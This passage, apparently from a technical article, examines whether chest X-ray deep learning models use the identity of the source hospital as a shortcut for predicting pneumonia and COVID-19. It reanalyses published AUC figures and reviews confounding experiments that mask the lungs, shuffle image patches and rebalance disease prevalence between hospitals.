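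Compton and colleagues also examined networks they had trained to detect disease at one or two of these hospitals. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict each X-ray's source from the network's internal features. The classifier separated the sources almost perfectly, even for hospitals that had supplied none of the disease network's training images. The same features predicted the disease with only 70–80% accuracy. The team trained separate classifiers for X-rays with and without the disease so that differences in disease rates could not help identify the source.

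This result shows that the disease networks contained information about the hospital, but not that this information affected their predictions. It may not even have come from training on disease. Compton and colleagues cite earlier work in which the features of a network with random, untrained parameters tended to group X-rays by scanner type.

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, narrowed down what the network might be recognising. They took 100,000 X-rays from each of the same four collections, saved them in the same format and size, and standardised each image's brightness values. In one experiment, they blacked out everything except the lungs, heart and the large vessels around them. A network still identified the source with 98.96% accuracy.

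Dack and Dai then cut each image into patches and shuffled them. The score fell only to 96.1%, so the network did not need the overall arrangement of the chest. Shuffling all the pixels, which keeps their brightness values but destroys texture, reduced the score to 57.8%. They concluded that brightness and texture were the main cues. Shape was also informative, since a network given only the outlines of organs and bones was right 88.6% of the time.

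Some of the texture may come from file compression. The NIH and PadChest images were originally PNG files, a format that preserves every pixel, while the Stanford and Boston images were JPEGs, which discard fine detail. The tiny squares in Compton and colleagues' test separated the PNG pair from the JPEG pair almost perfectly. Dack and Dai converted all the images to JPEG, but conversion can't restore detail lost in earlier compression.

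Recognising the hospital is harder when there are many to choose from. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, studied 18 public foundation models, which are large networks trained once and reused for many tasks. They trained linear classifiers on the models' internal features for 20,000 X-rays from three US health systems. The classifiers identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with an average accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 31.9% for always choosing the most common manufacturer. They identified the institution from 37 options with an accuracy of 46.6%, compared with 20.3% for always choosing the most common institution.

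Many of these models had learned from everyday photographs or microscope slides, so a network does not need training on chest X-rays to detect differences between scanners. Accuracy may have been lower for institutions partly because hospitals in the same health system share equipment and image processing. Zech and colleagues' network had only three sources to tell apart, and the images had reached the researchers through different archives. It may have been recognising how each collection was prepared as much as the hospital itself.

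## Did the models use the hospital to predict pneumonia?

The pooled model had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. Zech and colleagues wrote in the paper that the network had "likely" adjusted its predictions to each hospital's prevalence of pneumonia. Zech was more definite in his blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, which said that the network had learned to identify the hospital and that this had improved its performance.

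Hospital-only ranking ignores the images and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low score. It still had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The network trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.862 on the same set, so it ranked the X-rays about as well as hospital-only ranking did.

### Counting the pairs

AUC is calculated over pairs of one positive and one negative X-ray. The combined test set includes pairs with one X-ray from each hospital, which neither hospital's own test set contains. Zech and colleagues did not break their AUCs down by type of pair, but their published figures allow a reconstruction. These figures imply about 3,000 positives among the 8,388 Mount Sinai test X-rays and about 260 among the 22,062 from NIH.

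| Positive from | Negative from | Share of all pairs | Right order, hospital-only ranking | Right order, pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.8% | 100% | about 98–99.9% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.2% | 50% (all ties) | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.4% | 50% (all ties) | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.6% | 0% | unknown |

For hospital-only ranking, the shares give

AUC = (0.738 × 1) + ½ × (0.182 + 0.064) + (0.016 × 0) = 0.861

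which matches the published figure. For the pooled model, let a be the share of pairs it orders correctly when the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, and b the share when the hospitals are the other way round:

0.931 = 0.738a + (0.182 × 0.805) + (0.064 × 0.733) + 0.016b

Since b must lie between 0 and 1, a must lie between about 0.98 and 0.999. The pooled model therefore scored almost every Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia above almost every NIH patient without it. It was much less accurate at distinguishing patients with and without pneumonia at the same hospital.

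The hospital's pneumonia rate can't explain all of this. By the same calculation, the Mount Sinai network put about 89–91% of these pairs in the right order, and the NIH network about 79–81%. Each was trained on a single hospital's X-rays, so neither could have learned that pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai's patients were older and sicker, so it may be easy to tell one who has pneumonia from a healthier NIH patient.

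Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, found that differences in patients' prior risk can raise a network's score even within one hospital. They used X-rays from the Boston hospital and estimated each patient's risk of a finding from discharge summaries written before the X-ray. When they matched each X-ray that showed the finding with one that did not, from a patient at similar risk, the network's performance fell substantially. The researchers could not tell whether the network had been inferring how ill the patients were or whether high-risk patients are harder to classify.

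Even so, the pooled model's AUC on the combined test set was 0.069 higher than the Mount Sinai network's. Better ranking within the hospitals contributed less than 0.002 of that, and the rest came from pairs of images from different hospitals. A hospital shortcut would produce this pattern, but the pooled model had also seen NIH images in training, so it may have scored them better for other reasons. The natural data aren't enough to tell whether it used the shortcut.

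### Why training rewards the shortcut

A network trained on both hospitals has a good reason to use the hospital. Bayes' rule gives the odds of pneumonia for an X-ray as

odds of pneumonia = odds at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the lungs

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more common the lung findings are in X-rays with pneumonia than in those without. At Mount Sinai, a prevalence of 34.2% means odds of about 0.52. At NIH, 1.2% means odds of about 0.012.

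Suppose an X-ray shows a patch that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The probability of pneumonia is then about 72% at Mount Sinai and 6% at NIH. A Mount Sinai X-ray with fairly clear lungs, whose findings halve the odds, still has a probability of about 21%. A network that gives the correct probabilities will therefore rank the NIH patient with the patch below the Mount Sinai patient with fairly clear lungs.

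These probabilities minimise the training loss, so ordinary training pushes a network towards them if it can recognise the hospital. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that, for shortcuts in general, training calibrates a network to the prevalence in each group it can distinguish unless something prevents this. In this sense, the pooled model's adjustment for hospital may not have been a mistake. If the two hospitals' pneumonia rates stayed the same, it would improve the model's probabilities at both. But it would not help a doctor at either hospital decide which of two patients has pneumonia, and a new hospital may have a different rate.

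### Changing the prevalence on purpose

To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues created five cohorts of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each hospital. The overall prevalence of pneumonia was 5% in every cohort, but they varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. They also kept the prevalence equal for males and females. They trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on held-out X-rays with the same split (internal) and on the Indiana X-rays (external).

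The first AUC column below gives the calculated AUC for ranking X-rays by hospital alone. The other two give the study's results, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Cohort | Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only ranking | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
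| Balanced | 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| NIH mild | 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| NIH severe | 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

All four networks trained on unequal cohorts scored significantly higher on the internal test than the network trained on the balanced cohort. The more unequal the cohort, the higher the score, whichever hospital had the higher rate of pneumonia.

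The study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital is that the AUC changed with how well the hospital predicted pneumonia, which the researchers controlled. If sicker patients at Mount Sinai were the whole explanation, moving nearly all the pneumonia cases to NIH should have made the task harder, because the network would have had to score NIH patients with pneumonia above sick Mount Sinai patients without it. Instead, the AUC rose from 0.739 to 0.849.

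The size of the rise is also consistent with the models using the hospital. If a network ranked every X-ray from the high-prevalence hospital above every X-ray from the other, and ranked patients within each hospital as well as the original pooled model did, its AUC would be about 0.90 on the Mount Sinai severe cohort and 0.87 on the NIH severe cohort. These are close to the observed 0.899 and 0.849.

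The experiment does not identify which cues a network used to tell the hospitals apart. It could have used scanner texture, laterality markers, or differences between the two groups of patients, such as signs of age or fluid around the lungs. Any of these would raise the internal score in the same way.

### Did the shortcut do harm at Indiana?

Zech and colleagues concluded that exploiting the hospital "led to poor generalization on external datasets". Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the shortcut raised internal scores. All four networks trained on unequal cohorts scored significantly lower at Indiana than on their internal tests, while the balanced network did not (P = 0.88). But a higher internal score widens the gap between the two tests even if the Indiana score stays the same. The Mount Sinai severe network had a gap of 0.258, of which 0.160 came from scoring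 higher than the balanced network internally and 0.091 from scoring lower than it at Indiana.

To show harm, the team would have had to compare the networks with one another on the Indiana X-rays, and they reported no such test. The balanced network had the highest AUC there, but its confidence interval overlaps those of the other four. Its comparisons with those four are also not independent, because they all use the same balanced network and the same 39 positive X-rays. If that network happened to suit those 39 cases, all the others would look worse.

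The networks rank differently on another measure. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), also reports how they performed at Indiana with cut-offs that caught about 95% of cases. The balanced network correctly cleared only 4.8% of the X-rays without pneumonia, compared with 10.2% for the Mount Sinai severe network and 16.7% for the NIH mild one. Indiana had so few positives that one or two hard cases can determine such a cut-off, so its data can settle little, and these figures don't show that imbalance helped.

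The original pooled model's performance at Indiana also fits poorly with the claim of harm. Its AUC there was 0.815, the highest of the three original networks. The confidence intervals overlap, so pooling may not have helped, but there is no sign that it hurt.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore reflects an inflated 0.931 more than weak performance at Indiana. A test set from a single hospital contains no pairs of X-rays from different hospitals, so the Indiana result is more fairly compared with the pooled model's AUCs within Mount Sinai (0.805) and within NIH (0.733). The model did at least as well at Indiana as at either. Adding the Indiana X-rays to the combined test set raised the AUC slightly, to 0.934, so including an outside hospital in a mixed test set does not replace reporting its results separately.

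A hospital shortcut doesn't necessarily affect AUC at a new hospital. If a network treated every Indiana X-ray as coming from a low-prevalence hospital, it would lower all the scores but mostly keep their order. AUC would fall if, for reasons unrelated to pneumonia, some of the new hospital's X-rays looked more like Mount Sinai's and others more like NIH's.

### Adding a second hospital

Compton and colleagues tested the effect of pooling hospitals' X-rays on a larger scale, using the NIH, Stanford, Boston and PadChest collections. They trained one network on X-rays from a single hospital and another on X-rays from that hospital and a second one, then tested both networks on both hospitals. They did this for 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels, giving 108 settings.

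They used worst-group accuracy instead of AUC. They divided the test X-rays into four groups, by hospital and by whether the disease was present, and took the lowest of the four accuracies. This measure reveals errors that can have little effect on a combined AUC. In Zech and colleagues' test set, for example, a hospital shortcut gets pairs of an NIH positive and a Mount Sinai negative wrong, but these make up only 1.6% of all positive-negative pairs.

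Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, even though the networks were tested on that hospital too. A hospital shortcut should raise accuracy for positives from the high-prevalence hospital and negatives from the low-prevalence one, and lower it for the other two groups. Compton and colleagues found that pattern in 37 of the 47 settings. When they kept the total number of training images fixed, adding the second hospital lowered accuracy in 51% of settings.

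Pneumonia was one of the labels for which accuracy fell most when a hospital was added, while accuracy for enlarged hearts almost always rose. The researchers suggested that networks rely more on the hospital when the disease is hard to see, but noted that differences in labelling could also explain the pattern. Accuracy also depends on a cut-off, so some of the drop may come from shifted probabilities rather than worse ranking.

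The team then removed the link between hospital and disease by discarding X-rays, mostly negatives, until the disease was equally common in the data from both hospitals. In 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had hurt performance, the balanced network did better than the unbalanced one, but it beat the network trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those settings. Balancing also lowered performance in 26 of the 61 settings where pooling had helped, probably because it left less training data.

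Kina and Petersen tried an alternative that keeps all the images. They studied collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead. In their training data, 75% of the positive X-rays and 25% of the negatives showed a drain. A DenseNet-121 scored an AUC of 0.995 on test X-rays where drain and disease went together, but 0.23 where they did not. They then recalibrated the network's probabilities separately for X-rays with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. This changed the AUC to 0.73 on both sets of test X-rays.

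The network had therefore learned real signs of the disease, but the drain influenced its predictions more. The test sets were small, at 100 images, and the method requires knowing which X-rays show a drain. For the pooled pneumonia model, the equivalent correction would remove the advantage it gets from comparing hospitals. It would not change the order of patients within each hospital, so the AUCs there would stay at 0.805 and 0.733.

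Neither experiment tested a pooled network at a third hospital, as Zech and colleagues did at Indiana. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, for five findings that did not include pneumonia. A network trained on Boston and NIH X-rays had an average AUC of 0.85 on new X-rays from those hospitals but 0.69 at Stanford, where a network trained on Boston X-rays alone scored 0.73. Pooling appears to have lowered performance at the third hospital, which the Indiana data could only suggest. However, the pooled training collection was less than half the size of the Boston one, which could also explain the lower score. Pooling Boston with Stanford did no harm at NIH, where the pooled network scored 0.77 and the networks trained on each hospital alone scored 0.76.

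### When the source gives away the diagnosis

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained detectors on positive X-rays from one set of sources and negative X-rays from another. The source therefore predicted the disease perfectly, a more extreme version of the difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and NIH. DeGrave and colleagues, who carried out the marker-swapping experiment on COVID-19 detectors, found that such networks tended to rely on confounders instead of signs of disease.

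Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, tested this by switching the sources of the X-rays. They used one collection from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain and another assembled from several online repositories. They trained four networks on COVID-19-positive X-rays from the repositories and negative ones from Valencia. The networks detected 84–94% of COVID-19 cases in new X-rays with the same arrangement, but only 4–8% when the positives came from Valencia and the negatives from the repositories.

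Networks trained on the opposite arrangement still detected 42–80% of cases after the switch, but only 30–44% of their positive calls were correct, which implies that they also called nearly all the negatives positive. In both directions, then, the networks mostly classified X-rays by their source. Networks trained on Valencia X-rays alone, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals, had less impressive but more consistent results. They detected 59–71% of cases in Valencia and 57–72% in the repository collection.

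Dhont and colleagues also blacked out everything except the lungs before training and testing on the repository collection, and the networks did about as well as before. The shortcut therefore did not require letters or markers outside the lungs, and the researchers attributed it to overall differences in the images, such as contrast and noise.

### Predicting pneumonia without the lungs

In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with the lungs covered by a black rectangle. The networks still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the X-ray view. A radiology resident who looked at X-rays with the lungs removed found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, so the networks were unlikely to be relying on ordinary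 signs of disease left visible by the mask.

On NIH X-rays, the networks trained on images with the lungs masked out scored only 0.52 for pneumonia, while those trained on full images scored 0.62. This suggests that the cues outside the lungs were specific to PadChest. But the NIH images were unmasked, so the networks trained on masked images were tested on a new kind of image as well as a new hospital.

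All the training images came from PadChest, so the networks must have used cues other than differences between hospitals, perhaps related to scanners, wards or how ill the patients were. Balancing pneumonia rates between hospitals would not remove these cues.
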